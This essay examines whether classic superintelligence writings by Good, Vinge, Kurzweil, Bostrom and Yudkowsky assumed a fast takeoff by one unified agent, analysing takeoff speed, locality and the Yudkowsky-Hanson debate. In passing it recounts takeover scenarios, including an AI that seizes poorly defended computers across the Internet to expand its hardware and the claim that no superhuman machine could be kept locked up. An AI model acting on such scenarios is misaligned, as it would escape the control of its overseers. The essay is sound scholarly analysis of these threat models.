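# Did the classic texts on superintelligence assume a fast takeoff and a single unified agent?

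## The texts, the two claims, and what counts as assuming something

Superintelligence means intelligence far beyond the human level. The classic case for AI risk holds that people may one day build a superintelligent machine, fail to give it the goals they intended, and then be unable to stop it. A handful of writers developed the ideas behind this case between the 1960s and the 2010s. Critics have long objected that these writers assumed both that AI would leap from human level to vastly superhuman level in days and that the leap would take place inside one unified agent.

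*Agentic AI and the next intelligence explosion* (Evans, Bratton and Agüera y Arcas, 2026) describes the traditional picture as "a single, titanic mind bootstrapping itself to godlike intelligence", and calls its most fundamental assumption almost certainly wrong. Garfinkel, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, gives a more careful version in *Ben Garfinkel on scrutinising classic AI risk arguments* (Lempel, Wiblin and Harris, 2020). He says that many classic presentations "seem to presume" an abrupt arrival of human-like AI, and that this scenario was often "almost implicitly background".

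The best known of the classic texts, Nick Bostrom's *Superintelligence* (2014), fits these descriptions badly. It has a chapter titled "Multipolar scenarios" (p. 159), about worlds in which several powers coexist after machines have overtaken people, and a section on "Collective superintelligence" (p. 54). It also describes takeoffs that last for decades or centuries (p. 63). But in the preface, Bostrom promises a study of "the strategic choices available to a superintelligent agent that attains a decisive advantage" (p. vii). Both sides can quote him, and quotation alone will not settle much, because an author can mention a possibility and still rest the whole argument on its not happening.

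### The texts and their reappraisals

The classic texts, in order of date:

- 1965: I. J. Good, a British statistician, predicted in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* that such machines would design all later machines, and foresaw an "intelligence explosion".
- 1993: Vernor Vinge (1993), in *The Coming Technological Singularity*, forecast superhuman intelligence within thirty years and listed four routes to it.
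- 2008: Eliezer Yudkowsky argued with the economist Robin Hanson over whether one AI could rapidly outgrow the world, an exchange that Hanson and Yudkowsky (2013), in *The Hanson-Yudkowsky AI-Foom Debate*, later collected ("foom" is slang for the sudden ascent).
- 2014: Bostrom, a philosopher at Oxford, gave the case its fullest statement.

The main reappraisals came from people close to the field:

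- 2018: Paul Christiano (2018), in *Takeoff speeds*, argued that AI would transform the economy before the most powerful systems arrived.
- 2018 to 2020: Ben Garfinkel (2018), in *How sure are we about this AI stuff?*, questioned the standard disaster scenario, and in *On classic arguments for AI discontinuities* (2020) he pulled apart two hypotheses within it.
- 2019: K. Eric Drexler (2019), in *Reframing Superintelligence*, objected that earlier studies had "typically posited" something like a mind inside a rational agent.

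In 2025, Yudkowsky and Nate Soares restated the case for a wide audience in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and the dispute started again.

### What "fast takeoff" can mean

Bostrom uses "takeoff" to mean the transition from roughly human-level machine intelligence to intelligence far beyond humanity's combined ability (p. 63). He sorts takeoffs by duration alone. A fast one lasts minutes to days, a moderate one months to years, and a slow one decades to centuries (pp. 63–64). The pace depends on optimization power, which is the skilled effort that goes into improving the system, and recalcitrance, which is the system's resistance to improvement (p. 65).

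Rate of change in intelligence = optimization power / recalcitrance

In Bostrom's formula, the rate at which intelligence grows doubles if the effort doubles and recalcitrance stays constant, but doesn't change if both double. Bostrom calls the formula merely qualitative until someone finds a way to measure its terms. Its main use is to show the importance of the crossover, the point after which most of the effort to improve the system comes from the system itself (p. 63). From then on, each gain in intelligence also adds to the effort behind the next gain, so growth accelerates unless recalcitrance rises as quickly.

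Christiano uses the same words differently. He uses "fast takeoff" to mean a breakthrough within a small group, so the term covers where the change happens as well as how long it takes. In a slow takeoff, as he uses the term, AI visibly speeds up the whole economy before the most extreme growth begins, even if all this takes only a few years. The same events could therefore be a slow takeoff for Christiano and a moderate one for Bostrom.

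"Fast takeoff" covers three claims. Sudden emergence means that human-level AI arrives abruptly in a world that weaker AI has changed little. Explosive aftermath means very rapid gains once human-level AI exists, however it arrived. Local takeoff means that a single system or project outgrows the rest of the world, instead of the whole economy accelerating together. *Sudden emergence*, a wiki entry that credits Garfinkel with the term, describes it as "a discontinuity to (rather than from) AGI", where AGI is artificial general intelligence, a machine with roughly the full range of human abilities. The entry adds that people who speak of a "hard takeoff" often leave unclear whether they mean a discontinuity to AGI or from it.

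Human-level AI could emerge suddenly, improve explosively once it exists, or let one project outgrow the rest of the world, and each of these can happen without the other two. Suppose that in January the best AI in the world transcribes speech and sorts parcels. In March an imaginary laboratory called Harrow switches on a program that can do any desk job as well as a competent clerk, and for the next forty years that program and its rivals improve by a few percent a year. Human-level AI has emerged suddenly, but no explosion follows. Suppose instead that AI takes over one occupation after another for thirty years, until most of the economy runs on it. When the systems finally match people at everything, they far surpass the whole of humanity within a week, in every country at once, because everybody uses the same methods. This takeoff is explosive, but the emergence was gradual and the takeoff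 isn't local. Or suppose that Harrow's systems grow a little faster than everyone else's every year, until half a century later Harrow outproduces the rest of the world put together. That takeoff is local, although it never involved a jump.

Bostrom drew part of this distinction himself. Beside his diagram of the takeoff, he asks "How large a fraction of the world economy will participate in the takeoff?" and treats the question as related to speed but distinct from it (p. 63). His scale doesn't cover sudden emergence, because it measures time only from the point when a machine reaches the human level. Citing his pages on slow takeoffs therefore doesn't answer Garfinkel, whose complaint concerns the years before that point.

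### What "a single unified agent" can mean

The phrase "a single unified agent" also covers several claims. It may mean that one company, government or team gets to superintelligence well ahead of the others. Such a project can be enormous. Bostrom measures a project's size by the number of people whose desires control its design (p. 79), and he notes that the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, employed about 130,000 people at its peak (p. 84).

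A "single agent" can also mean that one power dominates. Bostrom calls the lead a project would need for this a decisive strategic advantage, meaning one "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination" (p. 78). A project that used its lead to suppress all rivals would create a singleton, a world order with one decision-making agency at the top. A singleton could be a dominant AI, a democracy, a tyranny, or a set of global norms with effective enforcement (p. 83). The outcome is unipolar if one power dominates after the takeoff and multipolar if several coexist. *Multipolar Scenarios*, by Arnold and Dakara, defines the multipolar case as one where no single AI or agent takes over the world.

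The other claim is that a superintelligence would be a unitary agent, meaning a single AI system that pursues one coherent set of goals. The opposite is a collective superintelligence, a system of many smaller intellects that together far outperform any present cognitive system (p. 54). The distinction is not sharp, because Bostrom thinks a collective could become a single unified mind if its parts grew integrated enough (p. 56).

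Suppose Harrow finishes first, but rivals backed by armies catch up before it can exploit its lead. One project led, but no power dominates. Now suppose five laboratories finish at the same time, and their governments sign a treaty and set up an inspectorate strong enough to enforce it on everyone. The result is a singleton run by a committee of humans, although no project led. If the governments fail to agree, each laboratory might go on running a machine with one coherent goal, which makes five unitary agents in a multipolar world. And if Harrow wins outright, its product might be ten thousand specialised programs with no common goal rather than a single agent.

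Separating the two claims shows that the critics do not all object to the same thing. Drexler objects to the unitary agent. Bostrom's chapter on multipolar outcomes does not answer him, because each of the rival powers in it could be a unitary agent. Garfinkel, summing up the standard scenario in 2018, wrote that "a single AI system experiences a massive jump in capabilities", which combines claims about the speed of the change, its location and the number of systems involved.

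### What "assume" can mean

The critics also use different words. Evans and colleagues write of an assumption, and Drexler of what earlier studies "posited". Garfinkel writes in one place that the classic presentations "presume" something and in another that their author "imagines" it. These are different criticisms, because a writer who imagines something may not rely on it in the argument.

Writers can be more or less committed to a claim. The table illustrates this with invented sentences about the claim that the takeoff will be fast.

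| What the writer does with the claim | Invented sentence | If the claim turns out false |
|---|---|---|
| Presupposes it | "Nobody will have time to react, so the safeguards must be ready beforehand." | The argument for early safeguards loses its support |
| Argues for it | "A machine that redesigns itself gets better at redesigning, so the takeoff will probably be fast." | The argument has a fault, and the critic still has to find it |
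| Reasons on condition of it | "If the takeoff is fast, the first project will have no rivals; if it is slow, there will be many." | The first half no longer applies and the second half does |
| Only illustrates with it | "Picture a machine that wakes on Monday and rules by Friday. One that took a century could want the same things." | The writer needs another picture |
| Rejects it | "The takeoff will last decades, because factories take years to build." | The writer was right |

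Refuting a presupposition does the most damage, because the writer has offered nothing in its defence. But the damage depends on how much the argument requires, and a weaker premise may be enough. The invented sentence about safeguards seems to require a takeoff of days, but a takeoff of two years would support the argument nearly as well if new safeguards take three years to build. Bostrom makes a similar point about moderate takeoffs, which he thinks leave too little time to develop or deploy new political or security systems (p. 64).

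A claim that a text argues for is a conclusion, not an assumption. Bostrom grants that a fast or moderate takeoff has no precedent "outside myth and religion", then sets out to give reasons for expecting an explosive one (p. 65). Someone who replies that he merely assumed it has skipped those reasons. The reasons may be poor, and if later chapters depend on the conclusion, refuting them undermines those chapters too.

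Writers usually aren't committed to every detail of their illustrations. Garfinkel retells the best-known one, in which a paperclip factory owner finds a superintelligent machine on his doorstep, tells it to maximize production, and watches it turn the world's resources into paperclips. Nobody claims that superintelligence would arrive this way. But Lempel and colleagues also recorded Garfinkel's unease that no one seemed able to describe the danger realistically, and that worry is fair. If every illustration contains the same sudden jump, readers may begin to suspect that the argument depends on it.

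The usual way to show that a writer assumed something he never stated is to remove the claim and see whether the conclusion still follows. *Superintelligence 6*, a guide to Bostrom's fourth chapter for an online reading group, lays the chapter out in ten numbered steps and separates what Bostrom wrote from the assumptions that "the argument seems to use". It gives page numbers for some steps, such as the claim that optimization power will increase after AI reaches human level, but not for others, such as the claim that recalcitrance will not grow much between crossover and superintelligence. Without that second claim the conclusion is in doubt, because a machine could get steadily better at improving itself and still slow down if each improvement were much harder than the last. The guide then includes a question about whether readers would have filled in the assumptions differently. They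 might well have, since more than one premise can often fill the same gap, and a critic who always picks the boldest one makes the text easier to refute.

Each criticism can lead to one of three findings. The writer may have held the criticised position in the text, either by presupposing it or by arguing for it. Readers may have taken the position from a text that only used it as an illustration or treated it as one case among several, which has to be shown from what readers wrote afterwards. The third possibility is that nobody held it. Conditional reasoning is harder to classify. A writer who describes both a fast and a slow takeoff, develops only the fast case and then draws a general conclusion has in effect presupposed a fast takeoff.

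The finding can also differ from text to text, so it matters which writers a critic is discussing. Evans and colleagues cite Vinge for the word "singularity" and the inventor Ray Kurzweil for the idea of a godlike mind. They do not cite Good, Yudkowsky or Bostrom, and a passage from *Superintelligence* cannot show whether they read Vinge and Kurzweil correctly.

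## Good, Vinge and Kurzweil: did the earliest texts describe one self-improving mind?

In a March 2026 paper, Evans and colleagues expect an intelligence explosion, and by the end they say it has already started. They expect it to happen between minds, as eight billion people work with hundreds of billions of AI agents (programs that carry out tasks on their own). They reject the traditional idea that it will happen inside one mind, "consolidating all cognition into a cold silicon point".

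Part of their evidence comes from today's reasoning models, which are language models that write out a long chain of intermediate steps before they answer. Two of them had helped to study a pair of these models, DeepSeek-R1 and QwQ-32B, and found that the steps read like a discussion in which distinct voices argue, question, check and reconcile. By amplifying the discussion, the researchers showed that it accounts for the models' greater accuracy on hard problems. Nobody had trained the models to do this. The habit appears when developers reward a model only for right answers.

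Evans and colleagues also draw on history. They think earlier leaps in intelligence came from new ways of joining minds together rather than from better brains. In their account, primates grew cleverer as their groups grew larger, language allowed each generation to start from what the last one knew, and writing and bureaucracy let institutions do things that none of their members understood. Their example is a Sumerian scribe who kept the grain accounts without understanding their role in the economy.

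This is too little to show that the idea of a single mind is almost certainly wrong. The historical argument is that AI will be plural if it follows the path of earlier transitions. A believer in the single mind could answer that software can copy itself and edit its own mind, and that no primate could do either. The finding about debates inside reasoning models concerns how a mind is built. A model that argues with itself still gives one answer and could still pursue one goal. If one such model came to dominate the world, the outcome would be unipolar.

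### Routes to superhuman intelligence

Anyone who looks up Vinge's essay of 1993, which Evans and colleagues cite, will find a good deal of their own position in it. Vinge remarked that people who speak of creating superhuman intelligence "are usually imagining an AI project", and he listed four routes:

- computers that are "awake" and superhumanly intelligent
- large computer networks that "wake up" together with their users
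- links between people and computers so close that the users themselves count as superhumanly intelligent
- biological improvement of the human intellect

Of the possibilities Vinge described, only the awakened computer is a standalone machine. He grouped the networks and the human-computer links under the name Intelligence Amplification, and thought they were very likely a much easier route than pure AI because the hardest development problems have already been solved in humans. The Internet was advancing fastest of all the projects he discussed, and he thought it might bring on the singularity first.

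Vinge also suggested that chess tournaments admit teams made up of a person and a computer, and that designers of office networks treat a group of colleagues as a "combination organism" and try to make it more effective than its members. In 2026, Evans and colleagues built their own forecast around such mixtures of people and machines, which they call "centaurs". They also describe agents that split into copies, share out a problem and recombine once they have solved it. Vinge had already described minds whose pieces could be copied and merged, and which would grow or shrink to suit the problem. He expected a strongly superhuman intelligence to be "a Society of Mind", a phrase he took from the AI researcher Marvin Minsky. Evans and colleagues call the debates inside reasoning models a "society of thought".

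Some of what Vinge wrote does suggest a single mind. His network would wake up as a single entity, and a mind made of many parts may still be one mind, a difficulty that also applies to Bostrom's collective superintelligence. When he argues that nobody could keep a superhuman machine locked up, he asks readers to imagine themselves as a lone prisoner whose jailers think a million times more slowly. But that argument would hold even if there were many such machines. Vinge treated a lone superhuman machine as one possibility among several, and not the easiest to reach, so his essay is poor support for the claim that the singularity meant a single mind.

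Kurzweil's book is worse support, although Evans and colleagues cite it directly after the words "godlike intelligence". In *The Six Epochs*, the opening chapter of *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil (2005) calls the singularity "the culmination of the merger of our biological thinking and existence with our technology" (p. 9). He expected billions of microscopic robots in the capillaries of the brain to extend human thought. The machine part of people's intelligence would then at least double in power every year while the biological part stayed the same, until the machine part predominated (p. 28). He still calls the result a "human-machine civilization" (p. 30).

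Kurzweil's chapter describes self-improving intelligence that could fairly be called "godlike", but not "single". Machines get access to their own source code and redesign themselves in a cycle that runs faster and faster (pp. 27–28). But to show why progress would accelerate, Kurzweil pictures a thousand scientists, each a thousand times more intelligent than today's scientists and thinking a thousand times faster, who invent ways of becoming more intelligent still (p. 24). He also imagines a million machines joining into one and then separating again (p. 26). He has intelligence spreading outward until it fills the universe (p. 29), which is nearly the opposite of cognition shrinking to a point.

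Kurzweil opens one section with a remark by the writer Michael Anissimov about the first transhuman intelligence, which "launches itself into recursive self-improvement" (p. 10). The remark could mislead a hurried reader, because it sounds much more like the titanic mind than anything Kurzweil argues for in the surrounding pages.

### Hours or decades

Vinge's view of speed is much closer to what the critics describe. He expected the change to come "perhaps in the blink of an eye", and he wondered what the world would be like "a month or two (or a day or two)" after it. Animals adapt about as fast as natural selection allows, he argued, but people can solve many problems thousands of times faster by running through possibilities in their heads. Minds that did this at far higher speeds would outpace people in the same way, and they would create still better minds in still less time.

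Vinge argued for an explosive aftermath rather than simply assuming one, but his argument is loose. The comparison with animals suggests a large change of pace without specifying how large, so it fits a takeoff of five years about as well as one of five days.

Vinge expected weaker AI to change the world before the singularity. He predicted that automation would take over higher and higher-level jobs and finally bring true technological unemployment. But he thought the event that set off the singularity would probably be unexpected, perhaps even to the researchers who caused it.

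The terms "hard takeoff" and "soft takeoff" aren't in the 1993 essay. Vinge used them five years later, in a message that Robin Hanson forwarded to a mailing list. Vinge (1998), in *Singularity*, sorted the possible futures into no singularity, a hard takeoff and a soft takeoff, and added that each takeoff could come about through many different mechanisms. Then he ranked the outcomes he thought likeliest:

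1. a "very hard takeoff with fine-grained distribution", which presumably means a sudden awakening spread across huge numbers of small connected devices
2. no singularity, because people never learn to manage the complexity of software
3. Intelligence Amplification, tied with "Metaman", the idea that humanity and its machines are together becoming one global organism, for which he expected a "gentle" takeoff

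Vinge's favourite outcome was therefore both very fast and widely distributed. Critics who treat a fast takeoff and a single agent as inseparable leave out that combination. Vinge saw a high possibility of a hard takeoff if AI was the mechanism, but he didn't include a stand-alone AI among the outcomes he ranked.

Vinge (2005) gave durations for soft and hard takeoffs in a lecture, *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005*. A soft takeoff lasts years, and people might never agree on when it began or ended. (Bostrom's later scale would usually class this as moderate.) A hard takeoff might last less than 100 hours and would come without obvious precursors. Vinge considered a hard takeoff plausible, even likely, and dreaded it. One attraction of Intelligence Amplification was that it might let researchers keep up with events, even if it didn't slow them down.

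Vinge returned to the idea in a 2008 essay, quoted by Gizmodo, in which he imagined a research group whose experiment finally works and transforms the world in "just a matter of hours". He based the possibility partly on the Slammer worm, a malicious program that had spread across the Internet within minutes in 2003, and partly on his old comparison with the rise of humans among the animals. A critic can fairly say that Vinge took a takeoff of hours or days seriously, but not that he relied on it, because he also kept open the possibility of a soft takeoff and spent much of his effort on how to bring one about.

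In his 2005 lecture, Vinge also listed Kurzweil's *The Singularity Is Near*, published that year, under soft takeoffs. This is awkward for the 2026 paper by Evans and colleagues, because one of the two writers they cite had already classified the other's book as an example of gradual change.

The classification was right. Kurzweil denied that there would be a break in the mathematical sense. He expected growth to stay finite, though it would look like a rupture to people who had not enhanced their minds (pp. 9, 24). He predicted that by the end of the 2020s computers would pass the Turing test, conversing so well that nobody could tell them from a person (p. 25), and he placed the really extraordinary expansion of intelligence in the mid-2040s.

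Kurzweil accepted the logic of the argument that a machine of human ability would immediately start a runaway cycle of self-improvement, but he disagreed about the timing. He thought that a hundred people from a shopping mall, asked to improve human intelligence, wouldn't get very far, even with longer memories and faster thinking. A hundred engineers would do better, but machines would need time to acquire an engineer's skills and knowledge. He also expected advanced AI to emerge from many separate efforts and become part of the whole civilization's infrastructure, which rules out a local takeoff. His two dates are about fifteen years apart, which falls between Bostrom's moderate and slow takeoffs, and the general acceleration he describes comes close to a slow takeoff in Christiano's sense.

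### One machine or a succession of machines

Vinge and Kurzweil both quote the same paragraph of Good, which Gizmodo describes as "rarely left out" of discussions of the singularity. If an early text gave rise to the idea of the titanic mind, it is most likely this one. In *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*, Good (1965) defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can "far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Good argued that because designing machines is an intellectual activity, such a machine could design better machines than people can, and an intelligence explosion would "unquestionably" follow, leaving human intelligence far behind.

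Good starts with one machine, which would be enormously expensive and which an instructor would teach much as one teaches a child. But he expected more to follow. "Later machines will all be designed by ultraintelligent machines," he wrote, and he thought the machines would create social problems that they might also be able to solve. He didn't discuss whether they would cooperate, compete or answer to one of them.

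In Good's main argument, a machine designs its successors rather than rebuilding itself. He discusses a machine that improves itself in only one sentence, and there he describes the improvement as gradual. He is answering an objection from a science fiction story, in which a machine refuses to design a better one for fear of losing its job. Good replies that such a machine "could gradually improve itself out of all recognition, by acquiring new equipment".

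Good thought the first ultraintelligent machine would more probably than not be built within the twentieth century. He did not estimate how long the intelligence explosion would last, either where he introduced it or in his conclusions. The closest he came was in a reply to the computer scientist B. V. Bowden, who had said on British television that there was no point in building a machine as intelligent as a man, since it was easier to make human brains by the usual method. Good answered that if anyone could build such a machine, then spending twice as much would fairly probably produce an ultraintelligent one. On that view the distance from human to superhuman intelligence is short, and a project that reached one might soon reach the other. But the remark was about money rather than time, and he offered no calculation to support the figure.

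Good's argument also doesn't establish how fast the machines would improve. It shows that each machine could design a better one, but it leaves out recalcitrance, the difficulty of making each further improvement. If the first machine needs a year to design its successor, and every later design takes twice as long as the one before, the machines keep getting better, as Good reasoned, but the tenth design takes 512 years. The word "explosion" suggests something much faster, and Good probably meant it to, but his argument doesn't imply a takeoff of days or weeks.

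Good also expected the world to have some preparation for the first ultraintelligent machine. He thought that until it was built, the best intellectual work might come from people and machines in a very close, "symbiotic" relationship, and that by about 1980 the results would probably attract large grants for further work. He argued for an intelligence explosion that began with one machine, but he didn't commit himself to a takeoff lasting days or to a single mind at the end of it.

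### The popular image

In their defence, Evans and colleagues may have meant to describe what most people understand by "singularity", not what Vinge and Kurzweil wrote. Their opening sentence allows this reading, since they write that the singularity "has been heralded" as a single mind without saying by whom. They may also be crediting Vinge only with the term.

Klainerman (2026), in *Will AI kill us all—or just make mathematicians obsolete?*, gives a narrower picture than Vinge did. Klainerman, a mathematician who doubts that an intelligence explosion is coming, traces today's fear of extinction to an essay that Vinge published in 1983. He quotes Vinge's plural phrase "intelligences greater than our own" but explains it as a single "superintelligent AI", which improves its own design and sets off a runaway process. He leaves out the networks, interfaces and biology of Vinge's 1993 essay.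 One mathematician's retelling can't establish what most people believe, but it shows how a reader might arrive at the picture that the 2026 paper attacks.

The defence doesn't work for Kurzweil. Readers normally expect a reference placed straight after a description to contain the thing described, but *The Singularity Is Near* describes people merging with their machines over several decades. A claim about the popular image would need other evidence, such as newspaper articles, films or a survey, and Evans and colleagues cite none for it.

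Their policy advice depends on the claim. They warn that a "monolithic singularity" framework leads to policies against "a technology that may never exist", and they would rather see effort go into institutions for a mixed society of people and AI, such as a labour department's AI that audits a company's hiring software for bias. That warning matters only if policymakers hold the monolithic view, and they name no policymaker who does and no policy based on it. They could have argued against Yudkowsky, who openly defended a hard takeoff by one AI, but they don't mention him.

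## Yudkowsky's debate with Hanson: a fast, local takeoff openly defended

Yudkowsky expected one AI to get far ahead of the rest of the world within weeks, and he argued for this view in public. He and Hanson debated it for several weeks in late 2008 on Overcoming Bias, the blog they shared. They debated it again in 2011 before an audience at the trading firm Jane Street, and their book includes a transcript.

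On 1 December 2008, Yudkowsky wrote that "we are likely to see a fast, local increase in capability" (p. 235 of the book). By "fast" he meant weeks or hours, not years or decades. He expected the AI to become far smarter than anything else around, and soon to produce technology that would take people decades to develop. He was forecasting this outcome as likely, which is a stronger claim than saying that a disaster is possible and people should prepare for it.

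### Why self-improvement should fizzle or run away

People have invented farming, writing and science, and each invention made later ones easier, but their brains hardly changed. Yudkowsky thought an AI could also improve how its own mind works. In his example, programmers ask an AI for a better algorithm for storing and retrieving memories. The AI uses such an algorithm itself, so it can install the new one and work on the next problem with a better memory (p. 240).

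Yudkowsky compared this to a bond (pp. 244–245). An investor who spends the interest receives the same sum every year. An investor who buys more bonds with it receives a larger sum each year, and the money grows exponentially. If y is the return, t is time and m is a constant:

Interest spent: y = m × t

Interest reinvested: dy/dt = m × y, which gives y = e^(m × t)

Self-improvement doesn't always get far. An optimizing compiler, a program that makes other programs run faster, might speed itself up by 50 percent and then never improve again. EURISKO, a program by the AI researcher Douglas Lenat, improved some of its own rules of thumb, made a few more changes and then stopped improving (p. 248). Yudkowsky compared the difference between self-improvement that stalls and self-improvement that continues to a nuclear chain reaction, which dies out if each neutron releases an average of 0.9994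 more and keeps growing if it releases 1.0006 (pp. 238–239). He expected AI to behave the same way. He argued that a gentle rise would require diminishing returns of exactly the right strength, a condition he called "the extremely narrow soft-takeoff keyhole" (p. 249).

The bond is an awkward illustration because its growth falls in the "keyhole" between a fizzle and an explosion. Money reinvested at 5 percent doubles about every fourteen years. A reader of Yudkowsky's post *Hard Takeoff* (2008) made a similar objection, that m can take any value, so nothing in the equation separates fast growth from slow.

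Yudkowsky expected something steeper because, he argued, human knowledge already grows exponentially, or faster, with brains that stay the same. If the brains improved as well, growth should be faster than exponential (pp. 248–249, 284). His favourite illustration was to ask what would happen to the steady doubling of computing power once computers did the research.

As with Good's machines, the answer depends on how quickly the research gets harder. Suppose the first doubling of computing power takes eighteen months, and machines do all the research and think twice as fast after each doubling. Ten doublings multiply computing power by about a thousand.

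| Research needed for each doubling, compared with the one before | Time for ten doublings |
|---|---|
| The same amount | 3 years |
| 1.5 times as much | 6 years |
| Twice as much | 15 years |
| 2.5 times as much | 50 years |
| Three times as much | 170 years |

Growth stays steady only if each doubling needs exactly twice as much research as the last. The doublings keep speeding up if they need less than that and keep slowing down if they need more. So Yudkowsky was right that the balance is delicate in the long run. But over the first thousandfold gain, a fairly wide range of returns to research produces a takeoff of years or decades. Even if the research never gets harder, the first doubling takes eighteen months, although the tenth takes about a day. Forethought's *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* later also allowed for a case between the two extremes, in which self-improvement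 only speeds up progress by some multiple.

### Where the weeks and hours come from

Feedback alone doesn't get a takeoff down to weeks, and Yudkowsky also relied on a rapid increase in hardware. In *Hard Takeoff* he imagined an AI running on a thousand processors and improving so slowly that it would need fifty years to make the changes it had already identified. The AI then takes over poorly defended computers across the Internet or finds a legal way to rent more. Ten thousand times as much computing power might make it improve only ten times as fast, but every later improvement would run on the larger system. Yudkowsky compared an AI that spreads to five thousand times as much hardware in five minutes with human ancestors, who took about five million years to grow brains five times as large.

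Yudkowsky gave other reasons to expect sudden jumps. Processors ran at two billion cycles a second, while a neuron fires perhaps a hundred times a second, so a well-designed program might think much faster than a person from the start. He also expected a jump when an AI became able to do AI theory the way human researchers do.

Yudkowsky's argument from chimpanzees has two parts. First, a human brain is only about three times as large as expected for a primate of human size, and the later stages of human evolution didn't take ten times as long as the earlier ones (p. 244). He concluded that natural selection, which has no insight at all, had met no diminishing returns on the way to human intelligence. Second, chimpanzees share about 95 percent of human DNA and have brains of much the same layout, yet only humans build a technological civilization. He suggested that general intelligence may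 have a threshold, like a machine that becomes far more powerful "once the last gear is added" (p. 260).

Yudkowsky called the threshold "only a light suggestion" and allowed that it might not apply to AI at all (p. 260). Hanson said he did not yet understand how brain sizes could show that returns don't diminish (p. 398). In 2011 he attributed the gap to humans gaining the ability to pass on culture, and argued that one such change was no reason to expect many more (p. 455). The comparison shows that a modest change in design can matter enormously, but it gives little support to a takeoff of weeks, since the change took millions of years and people then needed tens of thousands of years more to build up their knowledge.

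Yudkowsky didn't believe anyone could calculate the course of a hard takeoff (p. 268), but he offered a rough argument about its length. A two-gigahertz processor performs about 10^15 steps in a week and 10^19 in a century. Nobody knows how many steps a takeoff needs, and the range between those two figures is narrow on a scale that covers every possible number. He concluded that the takeoff will probably last less than a week or more than a century (p. 378), though he admitted that this was a "pretty naive version" of the argument.

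In a comment on *Hard Takeoff*, a reader called Phil objected that someone who can't predict the trajectory can't justify ruling out six months. Yudkowsky replied that one can estimate the size of the keyhole an asteroid must pass through to hit the Earth without knowing where the asteroid will go. Phil then pointed out that people would build the AI, perhaps over many years, and that it would still need parts from a human economy. This is the better argument, because a takeoff that begins with human programmers would probably run at a human pace at first. Yudkowsky allowed "some number of years" to bring an AI to the critical point (p. 400).

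### Hanson's case for shared growth

Hanson began the exchange with an imaginary company called UberTool. It finds tools that are good for improving one another, keeps the improvements to itself, and plans to continue until it can suddenly enter and dominate most industries (pp. 3–4). He asked what would persuade an investor that such a plan had even a tiny chance of working.

The nearest real case Hanson knew was Douglas Engelbart, who in 1962 proposed using computers to build tools that would help build better tools. Engelbart's team invented the computer mouse, and in 1968 it demonstrated hypertext and video conferencing to a thousand computer professionals. But it never became radically more productive, even at improving its own tools, and it lost most of its funding in the early 1970s (pp. 6–10). Hanson concluded that useful tools need thousands of small insights as well as a few key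 ones, and that the small ones usually come from a large community of makers and users.

Hanson applied the same thought to minds, distinguishing a mind's architecture, its few most important and least modular features, from its content, the many small parts that can be added or exchanged. If content matters most, he argued, AI developers will share standards and copy one another, and the whole AI industry may grow very fast without any single project pulling far ahead (p. 355). For one project to win, it would need a long run of powerful architectural insights. Twenty insights that each doubled a system's effectiveness would improve it about a millionfold, and Hanson thought even that "nowhere near enough" to take over the world.

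In 2010, Hanson compared minds to cities. Nobody expects a genius to discover a deep theory of cities, build a perfect one and use the profits to conquer everybody else. Cities work because people have got many details right, and Hanson thought minds were similar (pp. 232–233).

Hanson also looked at who had gained from earlier leaps. The first humans displaced their rivals almost completely. About half of farming's spread came from farmers taking new land and half from their neighbours copying them, and the Industrial Revolution gave Edinburgh an early advantage but did not let it take over the world (pp. 439–440). He thought later winners had taken less because information leaked more easily, and he expected this to continue (p. 14).

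These examples show that a head start in self-improvement has usually been worth less than its owner hoped. They are weaker evidence about an AI that can copy itself and redesign its own mind, because neither Engelbart's team nor Edinburgh could do that. Yudkowsky complained that Hanson's models contained cheap imitation humans who never became smarter or even faster (p. 360). Hanson replied that economists had plenty of models of how products improve, and that the dispute was about how easily a mind's parts could improve (p. 384).

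### The dispute over location

People who retell the debate often describe it as a disagreement about speed. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), where Yudkowsky worked, announced the book as a debate about whether AIs could improve themselves "very quickly". *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, a post on the blog *Astral Codex Ten*, describes Hanson's side as the belief that the AI revolution would be "a gradual affair".

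The transition Hanson expected was gradual only compared with Yudkowsky's. He thought that historical trends pointed to a transition of several years, after which the world economy would grow a hundred or a thousand times faster than before (p. 354). He guessed that it might then double every week to every month (p. 367). But he expected the transition to involve the whole economy, and he wrote that "the real sticking point seems to be locality" (p. 355). A few days earlier, Yudkowsky had likewise written that most of his critics objected to "fast", but Hanson objected to "local" (p. 236).

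As Hanson recalled it, the audience at Jane Street voted on whether the first movers in an intelligence explosion would soon dominate more of the world than the first movers in farming and industry had (p. 431). The proposition didn't mention speed of improvement. During the debate, Yudkowsky tried to separate the question of whether a vastly more capable mind was possible from the question of whether one group would get it first, and he accused Hanson of switching between them (pp. 454–456).

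Yudkowsky had separate arguments for locality:

- An AI that matched people in a field such as biological research would need a whole general mind behind it, so a population of narrow specialists was unlikely (p. 277).
- AIs with different designs could not easily exchange what they had learned. Two of them might see the same apple and form concepts of it that neither could read in the other (p. 278).
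- An AI could change its own code much more easily than it could sell the change to an AI written differently, so the gains would stay where they arose (p. 280).
- AIs clever enough to trade improvements would be clever enough to do AI theory, and by then a takeoff should already have begun (p. 281).

Yudkowsky based much of his argument for a local takeoff on the AI of his own day, when researchers shared little beyond data and a few algorithms. He acknowledged that improvements might spread if the field came to work differently. Hanson answered that new technologies usually begin in many incompatible forms and then settle on common standards (p. 339). The argument for locality therefore depended on a takeoff beginning before AI developers had settled on shared methods.

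### The brain in a box

The best-known phrase for the criticised picture comes from the 2011 debate, where Yudkowsky told the audience that he and his colleagues tended to imagine "a brain in a box in a basement" (p. 436). He said he loved the phrase and had stolen it from someone, whom he didn't name. In his version, a small team of programmers finds some new deep insights, adds them to what other scientists have published, and builds an AI clever enough to reprogram itself. He guessed that this would take about ten more major insights, certainly more than one and probably fewer than a hundred (p. 445).

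Hanson used the phrase for the rest of the evening to sum up what he found implausible, but it does fit Yudkowsky's position. In 2008 Yudkowsky had written that a takeoff would probably involve "a single coherent cognitive system" (p. 280). In *Hard Takeoff* he argued that one large mind would beat many small ones, just as four chimpanzees don't equal one human. He wrote that a thousand scientists who had together read every paper in a field would have to explain things to one another in words, while one mind that had read all the papers could connect them directly.

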